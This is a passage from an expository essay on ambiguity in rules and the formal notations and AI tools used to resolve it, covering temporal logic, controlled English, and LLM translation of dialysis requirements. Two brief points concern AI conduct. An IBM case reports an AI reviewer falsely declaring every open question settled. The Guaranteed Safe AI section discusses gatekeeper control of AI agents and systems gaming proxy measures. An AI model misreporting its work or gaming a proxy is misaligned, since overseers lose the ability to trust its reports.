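- Reading B: ∀a ∀f ∀r ((Approved(r, f) ∧ Modifies(a, f)) → MayApprove(r, f))

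The formulas differ only in their last term. In English, "without permission" doesn't specify whose permission it is or what it is for. The notation can express only a particular person's permission to do a particular thing, so the writer has to pick one. In the case where the trainee approved a file without authority and the agent later changed it with permission, Approved, Modifies and MayModify are true and MayApprove is false, so formula A is true and formula B is false.

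A writer who never noticed the ambiguity might still choose A, but the choice is now written down, where a colleague can question it. A writer who can't decide also can't leave the rule ambiguous, because joining the formulas with ∧ or ∨ produces a new rule with only one meaning. Using ∧ makes the rule stricter, so that an agent complies only if both permissions are in order. Using ∨ makes it looser, so that a single agent changing a single reviewer's file breaks it only if both permissions are missing.

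Formula B also settles a case that the English sentence doesn't address, in which two reviewers approve the same file but only one has authority. Because ∀r covers every reviewer, the unauthorised approval blocks any change, even though the other approval is valid. A company that thinks one valid approval should be enough needs a different formula.

Neither formula includes time. If an agent changes a file on Monday and gets permission on Tuesday, the formulas don't determine whether it broke the rule, because MayModify has no argument for the date.

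### Always and eventually

*Linear temporal logic*, or LTL, adds time. Engineers use it to specify how hardware, software and robots should behave. It describes a system's history as a *trace*, an endless sequence of states, where each state records which basic statements are true at that moment. LTL has four main operators:

- G x ("always"): *x* is true now and in every later state.
- F x ("eventually"): *x* is true now or in at least one later state.
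- X x ("next"): *x* is true in the next state.
- x U y ("until"): *y* is true now or later, and *x* is true in every state before that.

Suppose a company has the rule "Every alert must be followed by a review." The natural translation is G(alert → F review). Now consider a trace with two alerts and only one review:

| State | Alert? | Review? | F review | alert → F review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
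| 0 | Yes | No | True | True |
| 1 | Yes | No | True | True |
| 2 | No | Yes | True | True |
| 3 onwards | No | No | False | True |

In states 0 and 1, there is an alert and a review still to come. From state 2 on there are no more alerts, so "if there is an alert, a review follows" is true automatically. The last column is true in every state, as G requires, so the trace satisfies the formula.

G and F are "for every" and "there is" applied to moments in time. For every moment with an alert, there is a moment, then or later, with a review. The formula allows two alerts to share a review, just as "Everyone trusts some model" allows two people to trust the same model. It also sets no deadline, so a team that lets alerts accumulate all year and holds one review each December complies with it.

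The formula is unambiguous, but the author may have wanted a separate review for each alert. One attempted repair, G(alert → X(¬alert U review)), rules out a new alert until a review has taken place. The trace above now fails, but for a bad reason, since the formula forbids the second alert, which the reviewers may have no way to prevent.

A better approach is to number the alerts and require G(alert₁ → F review₁) ∧ G(alert₂ → F review₂), and so on. The author must then decide whether one meeting about both alerts counts as a review of each. With only the original two symbols, no LTL formula can require a separate review for every alert, because LTL can't count an unlimited backlog.

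The meaning of a formula also depends on which logic it belongs to. A variant of LTL called LTLf uses the same symbols for traces that end. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues give the example of a philosopher who must eat ice cream before it melts if she wants it. If the trace ends when the ice cream melts, G(wants → F eats) is enough. In ordinary LTL that formula would let her eat at any later time, so the specification also needs a symbol for melting and several more conditions. Similarly, if the trace is one day's log, the alert formula requires a review the same day in LTLf but not in LTL.

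### Meaning, understanding and intention

Readers can fail to understand a formula that has only one meaning, and they can understand it perfectly even when that meaning isn't what the author intended. People who recommend formal notation because it is "unambiguous" sometimes treat having one meaning, being understood, and matching the author's intent as a single property.

Two formulas with exactly the same meaning can differ in how easy they are to read. For example, ¬F¬x ("*x* is never false") means the same as G x ("*x* is always true"), but most people will find G x easier. In an experiment summarised by Chechik and colleagues, Shahar Maoz and Ilia Shevrin measured such differences with 181 participants and 59 formulas without time operators. Removing negation signs and using fewer operators were among the changes that helped most. Maoz and Shevrin then wrote a program that rewrites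 formulas into more readable equivalents, and a second experiment with 57 people gave strong evidence that it worked.

It is harder to test whether a specification matches its author's intention. Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks a system against its written requirements, from *validation*, which checks whether the system does what people want. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers have done far more work on verification. A proof can show that a system satisfies G(alert → F review), but only someone who knows what the rule is for can judge whether satisfying it is good enough.

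### How people misread temporal formulas

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2022) was the first detailed study of how people misunderstand LTL. It began after two of the investigators heard a roboticist introduce the logic with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The study surveyed students and researchers in four rounds. In the first, 90 students wrote questions for one another, and the investigators kept the ones that produced the most revealing mistakes. Later participants translated English into LTL and LTL into English, and judged whether particular traces satisfied particular formulas. Most questions concerned a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

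Greenman and colleagues later ran similar surveys that included LTLf. One group of respondents came mainly from a research symposium on LTLf. The table shows the share of wrong answers in both studies.

| Study | Participants | Wrong when writing a formula | Wrong when describing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57 students, after four lectures | 47% | 23% |
| 2022 | 29 researchers who had met LTL before | 28% | 15% |
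| 2022 | 11 students thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |
| Later | 22 students on a course about LTLf | 21% | 16% |
| Later | 24 symposium attendees and colleagues | 34% | 20% |
| Later | 31 students, from a textbook alone | 66% | 48% |

In the 2022 study, the most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out a G. Without its G, the alert rule becomes alert → F review, which applies only to an alert in the first state. Students also misread "until". In English, "I'll wait until she calls" doesn't promise that she will call, but in LTL, *x* U *y* is false if *y* never happens. About half of the 57 students missed this when describing formulas, and so did nine of the eleven who thought aloud. Others assumed that *x* must stop when *y* starts. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) uses this last mistake as a teaching example, showing the correct and mistaken readings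 side by side.

Fourteen people, some of them from the symposium group, made a subtler mistake when expressing "Red is on exactly once." They wrote F(red ∧ X(G ¬red)), which requires the red light to be on at some moment and stay off afterward, but also allows it to have been on earlier.

Even *Little Tricky Logic* contains a slip of this kind. It describes G(red) U ¬red as a formula that no trace can satisfy, but any trace in which the light is off in the first state satisfies it. The right-hand side of "until" is then already true, so the left-hand side does not have to hold.

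These percentages don't show how often professional specifications are wrong. The researchers chose questions that people had gotten wrong before, and participants answered without the tools that engineers normally use to check a formula. Some of the symposium group had only fifteen minutes, and fewer than half said they knew LTLf in particular. But real systems are far more complicated than three lights, which could make errors more likely.

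Other experiments tested whether people can tell if a specification is good enough for its purpose. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) used signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numerical quantities and time limits. Its 62 participants included members of the public and people who knew formal methods. Each saw 30 maps of a capture-the-flag game, with a specification for the blue team's plans. They chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, at least one plan that meets it loses, or no plan can meet it.

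Participants got 45% right on average, compared with about 33% for guessing. They did no better when the researchers replaced the formula with English text or a decision tree, although many preferred the text. They also leaned towards approval, and were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed the blue team to lose. The 13 participants who knew formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The researchers also reviewed 25 papers claiming that formal specifications were easy for humans to interpret, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

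Hurley and colleagues tried to improve on this by making people work through examples. They asked 55 participants to judge ten specifications each, this time with only two possible answers. Some participants first had to draw routes that met the specification, with or without feedback on whether the routes were correct. Those who drew routes scored 67% with feedback and 66% without, while a control group that didn't draw any scored 62%. The differences weren't statistically significant, and drawing routes roughly doubled the time people took.

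The errors in this experiment suggest that misreading the symbols was only part of the problem. When a specification allowed a loss, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They understood the constraints well enough to find winning routes, but missed the losing routes the specification also allowed. One participant had a better strategy. They imagined a "suicidal" robot trying to get caught and checked whether the specification would stop it.

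*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) found that people without training in logic could write and understand LTLf queries about an AI agent's behaviour through a purpose-built interface. This suggests that better tools can help readers. It doesn't contradict the capture-the-flag results, because asking to see a certain kind of behaviour is much easier than checking that a specification excludes every bad one.

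Experts need such tools too. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) presents STL formulas for dangerous driving situations, written with a program that displays what a formula means and generates examples. The paper reports that the program was useful for people with a background in logic, like those who wrote the formulas, as well as for beginners. Language models can now produce such formulas, but *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that people without expertise still struggle to tell whether a valid formula matches the original requirement.

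### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan for formal specification in AI is to prove that an AI system is safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing can't provide enough confidence in very capable systems, because testers may miss a serious failure. Their proposal has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
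- A *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

One of their simpler examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. The specification might list forbidden sequences, and the world model might describe how the machine turns instructions into DNA. The verifier would then have to show that no instruction produces a listed sequence.

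The guarantee depends on the world model and the specification. If the list omits a dangerous sequence, the machine can make that sequence even though the proof is correct. If the real machine behaves differently from the model, the proof may not apply to it. Likewise, if the specification were G(alert → F review), a verifier would approve an AI system that answers a year of alerts with one review.

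The paper uses a simple calculation to show how errors in the world model accumulate. Suppose the system provably meets its specification for *n* steps according to the model, and the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most *ε*. The system then meets the specification in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps but about 37% over 10,000. A proof about a long-running system therefore needs an extremely accurate model.

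The specification is at least as difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of specifying safety from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (a specification that encodes everything humans might want in every context). At level 2, an opaque AI system interprets a natural-language specification, which is roughly how a judge model works. Level 3 uses handwritten formulas for limited properties that are fairly easy to express.

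A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to formalise. "Harm" is vague, and, as the authors note, whether advice is harmful can also depend on many facts about the world. Developers could substitute something easier to measure, but a system that optimises hard for that measure may find cases where the measure no longer tracks harm.

The main objection the paper considers is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough, even in principle. The paper responds that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a less reliable model yields a weaker guarantee. It also argues that an AI system could pose a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would itself show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Finally, it says every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and the approach it proposes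 makes them explicit.

The last reply is right, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantees would be strong enough to be useful. The argument about dangerous plans seems weaker. To carry out a harmful plan, an AI system has to predict one course of events well, but a safety guarantee has to cover everything the system might do.

People are especially hard to model. The authors doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and understandable, and suggest listing a range of things people might do and checking the specification against all of them. That is a sensible precaution, but if the range includes people who act recklessly on ordinary advice, a chatbot may be able to say very little that is provably safe.

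The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put part of this plan into practice. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced a programme under Dalrymple to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in tasks such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should run only with such a gatekeeper in place.

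By May 2026 the programme had changed course. Its new director, Nora Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that AI has advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved £18 million to tools that help AI agents write formal models and proofs. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, where an earlier US military research programme provides a precedent. Its formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. ARIA's programme is due to end in late 2027.

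If AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will have less reason to check the proofs and more reason to check the statements being proved. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them. ARIA is funding ways to show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and Hurley and colleagues also suggest showing edge cases automatically. For the alert rule, a program could show the author the trace with two alerts and one review and prompt them to mark whether it is acceptable.

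## Notations that keep ordinary words inside a formal structure

A *controlled natural language* is a natural language with restricted grammar and often a restricted vocabulary. Its sentences look like English, so people can read them without learning logic, but the restrictions remove some of the readings that full English would allow. Some controlled languages exist only to help human readers. Aircraft maintenance manuals, for example, use Simplified Technical English, which has a list of approved words. Others have a formal semantics, so a program can translate each sentence into logic.

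### Attempto Controlled English

According to Gao's *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (2019), Attempto Controlled English (ACE), from the University of Zurich, was the first controlled language that a program could translate into predicate logic. Its designers wanted people who know a subject such as banking to be able to write exact specifications without knowing logic.

In *Attempto Controlled English (ACE)*, Fuchs and Schwitter give the example "The customer enters a card with a code." In ordinary English, this could mean that the customer uses a code to enter the card or that the card has a code on it. ACE always attaches a phrase like "with a code" to the verb, which leaves only the first meaning. The program then shows the writer a paraphrase with brackets around "enters a card with a code". A writer who meant the second has to rephrase the sentence as "The customer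 enters a card that carries a code", because ACE always attaches a clause beginning with "that" to the noun just before it.

Attempto's *ACE 6.7 Interpretation Rules* settle many other choices in the same way:

- "And" groups more tightly than "or", unless there is a comma before the "and".
- Scope follows word order, so "Every customer types a code" allows each customer a different code.
- "A" means "there is at least one" and never "every". "A cat is an animal" means only that some cat is an animal.

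These rules give each ACE sentence one meaning, but someone who reads it as ordinary English may still find several. The official meaning can also be unnatural. Gao notes that ACE links "he" to "an actor" rather than to "Brad" in "Brad is an actor. He is handsome." Gao also thinks that casual users will need many attempts to write a grammatical ACE sentence. Reading ACE seems easier than writing it. *How Controlled English can Improve Semantic Wikis* (2009) reports an experiment in which people with no relevant training quickly learned to understand ACE sentences.

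### The approved-file rule in ACE

Leaving permission aside, a writer might state the file rule as "An agent does not modify a file that a reviewer approves." Most people would take this to cover all agents. In ACE it means that at least one agent modifies no such file, so a company with a hundred agents would comply even if ninety-nine of them modified approved files.

An if-then sentence avoids this problem, because in ACE "if an agent…" covers every agent. The two readings of the full rule then become:

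- Reading A: If a reviewer approves a file and an agent modifies the file then the agent holds a modification-permission that covers the file.
- Reading B: If a reviewer approves a file and an agent modifies the file then the reviewer holds an approval-permission that covers the file.

ACE lets writers make compound words with hyphens, and these two compounds play the same role as MayModify and MayApprove in the logical formulas. The translation settles only some questions.

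| Question | After translation |
|---|---|
| Is the permission for modifying or for approving? | Settled by choosing A or B |
| Does the rule cover every agent, file and reviewer? | Settled: it does |
| Is permission an authorisation or just write access? | Open |
| Is a file a stored copy or the document itself? | Open |
| Does changing who can open a file modify it? | Open |
| Who can give permission, and can they imply it? | Open |
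| Does the rule apply if the approval came after the change? | Newly open |

The English rule didn't raise the last question, because "has approved" puts the approval first. Fuchs and Schwitter allow only the simple present tense and rely on the order of the clauses to show the order of events. In logic, though, "P and Q" means the same as "Q and P". If an agent edits a draft on Monday and a reviewer approves it on Tuesday, the translated rule may count Monday's edit as a breach.

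ACE leaves the meanings of words open on purpose. Fuchs and Schwitter write that users decide how to use a word and "bear the consequences". They also banned "must" and other modal verbs, which they thought showed that a writer was unsure of the facts. That ban is awkward for anyone who wants to write rules in ACE. *Discourse Representation Structures for ACE 6.5* (Fuchs, Kaljurand and Kuhn, 2009) describes a later version that includes modal statements.

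### EARS templates

Engineers at Rolls-Royce took a simpler approach with the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, or EARS. *Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS)* (2009) describes how they applied it to requirements for aircraft engine control systems. A writer picks a sentence template and fills in the blanks with ordinary English. Darif, El Boussaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification*, list the templates, which differ mainly in their first word:

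| Keyword | When the requirement applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | Always | The control system shall prevent engine overspeed. |
| When | After an event | When the aircraft commands continuous ignition, the control system shall switch it on. |
| If… then | After an unwanted event | If the airspeed fault flag is set, then the control system shall use modelled airspeed. |
| While | During a state | While the aircraft is in flight, the control system shall keep fuel flow above a minimum. |
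| Where | If the product has a feature | Where there is overspeed protection, the control system shall test it before departure. |

Writers can also combine keywords, as in "While the aircraft is on the ground, when…".

Every template requires a system and a response. The file rule has neither, because it forbids an action without specifying what should happen if an agent attempts it. An engineer might rewrite it as "When an agent without permission to modify an approved file submits a change to it, the file store shall reject the change." To write this, the engineer has to decide that the file store enforces the rule and that it blocks the change rather than reporting it, neither of which the original rule specifies.

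But the blanks can hold any English. "When an agent modifies a file that a reviewer has approved without permission, the file store shall undo the change" fits the template and is just as ambiguous as the original rule. EARS makes clear how the condition relates to the response, but it doesn't remove ambiguity inside either one or specify how soon the response must come. NASA's requirements tool FRET goes further by translating sentences from its own controlled language into temporal logic.

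A dictionary can restrict what goes in the blanks. If it defines "modify" as "change the stored contents of", changing the access settings doesn't count. Few controlled languages include such a dictionary. Darif and colleagues reviewed 133 studies from 2000 to 2024 and found no way to control the vocabulary in 83% of them.

### Evidence that structure helps

Of the 133 studies, only 21 report that companies used the approach, and most offer no validation or just a few worked examples. Darif and colleagues summarise some better evidence. In an experiment with 107 participants, Kopczynska and colleagues found that templates made requirements more complete, clear and verifiable without taking extra time. Großer and colleagues scored five well-known templates against 39 quality rules and found that four of the templates improved completeness and expressiveness. These results don't show how often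 two people read the same requirement differently.

The most detailed recent comparison tests AI agents that write software. In *Skeleton Coding*, Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2026) took existing programs, generated several kinds of specification from each, and asked agents to rebuild the program from one specification without seeing the original. One kind described the program's behaviour in EARS sentences. Another was a "skeleton", a code-like outline that names each function with its inputs and outputs and states in prose what the function must do.

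Specifications that described the program's structure, as skeletons do, raised the average share of tests passed from 72% to 89% on one benchmark and from 29% to 74% on another. Specifications of behaviour alone, including the EARS sentences, added at most 9.4 percentage points. The skeletons also contained design information that the EARS sentences left out, so this isn't a fair comparison of the notations. A better comparison is with ordinary prose documents that described the design. Longer versions of these raised the pass rate from 61% to 71% on the first benchmark and from 40% to 53% on the second, but the best skeletons still did better. Overly detailed skeletons made the smaller models perform worse.

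Golatkar and colleagues also work out what happens when a judge model checks code against a prose description. Let *β* be the share of violations that the wording, taken literally, allows, and let *e* be the share of the remaining violations that the judge misses. The judge then wrongly accepts a violation with probability

ε = β + (1 − β)e

If the wording allows 10% of violations and the judge misses 5% of the rest, ε is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 14.5%. Even a perfect judge would accept 10% of violations. In the file rule, an agent that uses write access without authorisation commits a violation of this kind if the author meant authorisation but wrote only "permission". Catching it requires a better definition of "permission".

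### A specification reviewed by AI

Another option is to write in free prose, add mathematical notation where exactness matters, and have an AI model look for ambiguities. *Enhancing Formal Software Specification with Artificial Intelligence* (Abu Nassar and Farchi, 2026) describes a trial of this at IBM Research on a simulation of how knowledge grows in an organisation. In the simulation, links between inventors show who talks to whom, and an outsider can add links. A *clique* is a group in which everyone is linked to everyone else. A clique may produce a new item of knowledge, with a probability equal to the number of items its members own divided by the total number of items.

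At first the developer had the AI write code straight from the description and corrected the code by looking at the results. The whole exercise took about four hours. The developer then started again and asked the AI to review the description before writing any code. The review revealed that the formula divides by zero at the start, when nobody owns anything. It also raised the questions of whether the outsider's links were permanent and whether smaller groups inside a clique count as cliques. After some clarifications, the AI rewrote the specification and wrote code that ran correctly the first time. This took 20 minutes, a sixth of the time the same part had taken before, according to Abu Nassar and Farchi.

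That is a large saving, but it comes from one developer and one simulation. The developer had already built the simulation once, which would make anyone faster the second time. Nobody inspected the code, so "correctly" means only that the results looked right. The AI also sometimes left out parts of specifications longer than a few pages.

In its second report, the AI called the specification unambiguous and said every earlier point was settled, but the developer had never answered the question about smaller groups. In the five-person example, suppose the outsider links inventors 1 and 4. If only the largest possible groups count, there are three cliques, and one contains the new link. If every group of two or more counts, there are ten, and two contain it. The simulation picks a clique at random, so the chance of picking one with the outsider's link is 1 in 3 on the first reading and 1 in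 5 on the second. The outsider earns rewards only from cliques with that link, so the choice of reading affects what the simulation was measuring, yet the program would run without errors either way.

### The competent reader

In February 2026, Danslav Slavenskoj of the company Lingenic made a much bolder case for combining formal structure with ordinary words. Slavenskoj (2026), in *The Competent Reader*, argues that language models make Leibniz's universal notation possible at last. The argument goes roughly as follows:

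1. Leibniz wanted a notation that could express all human knowledge without ambiguity, build complex ideas from simpler ones, and not depend on any one language.
2. What such a notation needs, and all it needs, is a "competent reader" who can handle formal notation and also understands ordinary words.
3. No such reader existed. People understand words but can't master a dozen formal systems at once, while older programs could process formulas but not understand words. Frege, Carnap and their successors failed for this reason.
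4. Since about 2024, language models have been able to do both.
5. Meaning is not in the symbols but arises between writer and reader, so no notation can remove lexical ambiguity and still keep the words of natural languages.
6. The notation should therefore fix the structure, and the reader should work out what the words mean.

Slavenskoj's own notation combines more than a dozen formal systems with words from any human language.

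Premise 5 fits the experience with ACE and EARS, which leave word meanings to their users. Premise 3 is historically doubtful. Frege's notation did what he designed it to do, and Leibniz got stuck because he couldn't list the simple concepts, a problem that a more fluent reader would not have fixed. The weakest point is premise 2's claim that a competent reader is enough. Two readers fluent in both logic and English can still disagree about whether "permission" includes write access.

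One of Slavenskoj's examples is ambiguous despite its formal structure. It is a formula for "all birds that are not penguins can fly", with a probability of 0.95 attached. That could mean that 95% of such birds can fly, or that there is a 95% chance that all of them can. Ostriches can't fly, so only the first reading is plausible. A sensible reader will choose it, but only by using knowledge about birds. If the subject were unfamiliar, the reader would have to guess.

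Slavenskoj reports that, in a test, several language models read the notation's specification and other files on Lingenic's website and understood all of it at the first attempt. The article doesn't name the models or give any questions, scores or criteria for a correct answer. The test also didn't include the same content in plain English for comparison, so even a perfect result wouldn't show that the notation helped.

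### Whether language models notice ambiguity

A reader interpreting ordinary words has to notice when they could mean more than one thing. Models were bad at this in 2023. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell out the different meanings of ambiguous sentences, human raters accepted only 32% of its answers, compared with 90% of those written by linguists.

Later models are better at spotting ambiguity when asked to look for it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. Most of the models recognised about 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions, though they also flagged many clear ones. But when the task was just to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. They asked even less often when given relevant background passages. The models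 were fairly old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest.

Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested newer models. Their questions included requests for database searches with scope and structural ambiguities. They posed each question once for every possible reading, with a simulated user who intended that reading and would answer questions about it. They counted a conversation as clean if the model made no wrong assumptions and asked no repeated or irrelevant questions.

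Under this design, a baseline model that always answered immediately with one valid reading would satisfy exactly one of the users for each question. With 1,141 database questions and 2,689 users, 42% of its conversations would be clean. The table compares the baseline for each set of questions with the actual results.

| Clean conversations | Factual questions | Database searches | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
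| Always answering with one valid reading | 31% | 42% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31% | 38% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32% | 36% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4, told to ask when unsure | 25% | 17% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4, with the best prompt | 39% | 45% | 32% |

Without special instructions, both models did no better than guessing which reading was meant, and they did much worse on charts. Telling GPT-5.4 to ask questions reduced its wrong assumptions, but it then asked too many useless questions. The most careful prompt, which Dutta and colleagues developed from earlier mistakes, scored only slightly above the baseline on two sets and just below it on the third. Longer conversations may not help much either, since *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) found that models handle ambiguity worse with each turn.

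Stronger models have come out since, and they may do better. A long rule document may also contain clues to the intended meaning that a one-line question lacks. Still, the available evidence is against relying on the reader to settle what words mean, especially when the reader is a judge model in training, which can't ask for clarification. Slavenskoj's proposal to let notation fix the structure is sensible and doesn't depend on the reader settling what words mean.

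The rest of the argument would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could write the same rules in plain English and in the notation, then ask several models for verdicts on cases where the possible meanings give different answers, such as an agent with write access but no authorisation. If the models agreed with the rules' authors more often when given the notation, that would be evidence for the argument.

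## Translating a sentence into a formula

Most rules are first stated in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into formulas. This translation, called *formalisation*, usually involves choosing one reading of a sentence. For example, one requirement for a dialysis machine, which filters the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, is that the connectors to the patient's artery and vein must be "connected to the patient simultaneously". Let A stand for "the arterial connector is attached" and V for "the venous connector is attached". An engineer could write A ∧ V, which is true only when both connectors are attached, or A ↔ V, which is also true when neither is attached.

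| State | A ∧ V | A ↔ V |
|---|---|---|
| Both attached | True | True |
| Neither attached | False | True |
| Only one attached | False | False |

An unused machine in a storeroom violates A ∧ V but satisfies A ↔ V. "Simultaneously" could also mean that staff must attach both connectors at the same moment. Neither formula can express this reading because neither includes time.

Whichever formula the engineer picks, the specification won't show that there was a choice. A colleague who reads A ↔ V can't tell whether the engineer considered A ∧ V and rejected it or never thought of it.

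On the other hand, writing a formula can expose a choice that everyone had missed. In *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, de Bruijn and Dekkers (2010) discuss a requirement for an overview of old and new values "with difference percentages". Three experienced reviewers all took this to mean the difference between the two values in per cent. But a programmer has to choose what to divide the difference by, and may type (new − old) / old without noticing the choice. If a value rises from 80 to 100, the difference is 25% of the old value but 20% of the new one.

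### Five translations of one requirement

Language models can now translate requirements into formulas. *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) describes a tool that converted 71% of a set of automotive requirements into formal specifications, and work on translation into temporal logic that reached 94.4% accuracy. It lists ambiguity and the lack of standard datasets with correct answers among the main open problems. These problems are connected because a sentence with two readings has no single correct translation, so a translator's score depends on which reading the dataset's author chose. The paper recommends that experts review the output, which should help, although experts also misread formulas.

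A system called VERIMED looks for ambiguity by translating the same sentence several times. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, tested it on 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. It uses a *solver*, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. The process has five steps:

1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, translates one requirement five times in separate calls. A high randomness setting lets the translations differ.
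2. The solver compares every pair of formulas.
3. If two formulas aren't equivalent, the solver produces a *witness*, a concrete state of the machine in which one is true and the other is false.
4. The model receives the witnesses and rewrites the English sentence. The process then starts again with the new sentence.
5. Once all five translations agree, a person reviews the new sentence.

The comparison in step 2 has an exact definition. Let T₁ and T₂ be two translations of a requirement, and let C be the background facts, for example that a flow rate is never negative. The translations agree if neither of these formulas can be true in any state:

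- C ∧ T₁ ∧ ¬T₂
- C ∧ T₂ ∧ ¬T₁

The machine's rules for detecting air in the blood show how this works. One requirement sets a limit of 0.2 mL of air when the flow past a sensor is "in the range of 0 to 200 mL/min". The next sets a limit of 0.3 mL for 200 to 400 mL/min. A flow of exactly 200 falls in both ranges. Let *f* be the flow and *L* the limit, and suppose the model translates the first requirement in two ways:

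- T₁: (0 ≤ f ≤ 200) → L = 0.2
- T₂: (0 ≤ f < 200) → L = 0.2

The solver first looks for a state in which T₁ is true and T₂ is false. T₂ is false only if *f* is below 200 and *L* isn't 0.2, but T₁ is also false in that case, so there is no such state. The solver then looks for a state in which T₁ is false and T₂ is true. T₁ is false if *f* is from 0 to 200, including 200, and *L* isn't 0.2. T₂ can be true in such a state only if *f* is exactly 200, so one possible witness is *f* = 200 and *L* = 0.3.

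This raises the question of whether the limit may be 0.3 mL at exactly 200 mL/min, which an engineer can answer without being able to read logic. A test for contradictions might not have raised it. If both requirements include 200 mL/min, the machine needs two different limits at that flow, but the set as a whole can still be consistent because the requirements don't conflict at 100 mL/min.

VERIMED flagged 12 of the 64 requirements as ambiguous. After up to five rounds of rewriting, it flagged none. The paper's more detailed counts are less reliable because they include 14 distinct formulas for a requirement that the model supposedly translated only five times.

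### Why agreement is not fidelity

The rewritten sentences produce consistent translations, but their meaning came from the model's interpretation, which in some cases went well beyond clarifying the wording.

| Original requirement | Rewritten requirement | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The lower air limit applies from 0 to 200 mL/min and the higher one from 200 to 400 | A flow of exactly 200 belongs to the lower range | The limit at 200 is now 0.2 mL |
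| A pump delivers anticoagulant at the set rate or set volume | It delivers it at exactly the set rate | Delivering a set volume is no longer an option |
| The blood pump can't be started after staff confirm that the dialyser is empty | It can't be started or kept running | A pump that is already running must stop |
| The fluid's temperature "parameter" must be within 33 to 40°C | The temperature "setting" must be within that range, inclusive | The rule covers the setting, and both endpoints are allowed |

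The choice at 200 mL/min is the cautious one, because the machine tolerates less air. But nothing in the original requirements supports it over the alternative, and an engineer may have meant the opposite. Dropping the set volume is more serious, since it removes something the original explicitly allowed. The reviewer of the final sentence could catch these changes, but it would probably be safer to show them the witness and ask what should happen before the model rewrites anything.

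VERIMED can also miss an ambiguity, because one model may interpret a sentence the same way in all five translations, where five engineers might differ. With the approved-file rule, the model might always attach "without permission" to "modify", so that all five formulas express reading A. VERIMED would then find no ambiguity, even if the company intended reading B, which freezes files that a reviewer approved without authority.

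Ambiguous words are even harder to detect, because every translation has to use the same list of 85 variables. A list for the file rule might have a single variable for whether an agent has permission. All five translations would use it and agree, whether the author meant authorisation or write access. Something similar seems to have happened with a requirement to bypass the dialyser if the fluid's concentration is "incorrect". The rewritten requirement explains what bypassing involves, and its translations now agree, but it keeps the word "incorrect" without specifying which concentrations are incorrect.

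Disagreement between translations does not always mean that a sentence is ambiguous. VERIMED flagged as ambiguous a requirement that, if the machine removes too much fluid, it be put "in bypass" and an alarm sound. The rewrite changed little except "put the machine in bypass" to "activate bypass mode". Most engineers would probably see no difference in meaning, so the model may have translated the original inconsistently.

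Hall and Eiers acknowledge that they don't directly measure whether a formula is faithful to what its author intended. They use several indirect checks, including *round-trip translation*. The model turns each formula back into English, then translates that English into a new formula, and the solver checks whether the new formula is equivalent to the original. All 64 dialysis requirements passed. Of the 144 requirements for a pump that lets patients give themselves pain relief, 135 passed at first and the other nine passed after one repair.

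This shows that the model can describe a formula in English without losing any of its content, but not that the formula was right. Suppose the model wrongly translates the file rule as reading B. Its English description might be "If an agent modifies an approved file, the reviewer must have had permission to approve it." That translates back to reading B, so the formula passes. Hall and Eiers also compare the wording of the original and reconstructed sentences, which were very similar on average. But similar wording is weak evidence of the same meaning, since changing "below" to "above" reverses a rule and leaves almost all of its words the same. The English description is more useful if the rule's author reads it, because an author who wanted reading A would notice that the description is about the wrong person's permission.

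In another experiment, Hall and Eiers put a deliberate error into each of the 64 requirements, one at a time. One rule required the machine to disconnect the dialyser from the dialysis fluid and sound an alarm when the fluid was too cold, and the altered version required the opposite. None of the errors made the requirements inconsistent with each other. Comparing each altered formula with the original caught 63 of the 64 errors, but this works only if someone already has a formula they trust.

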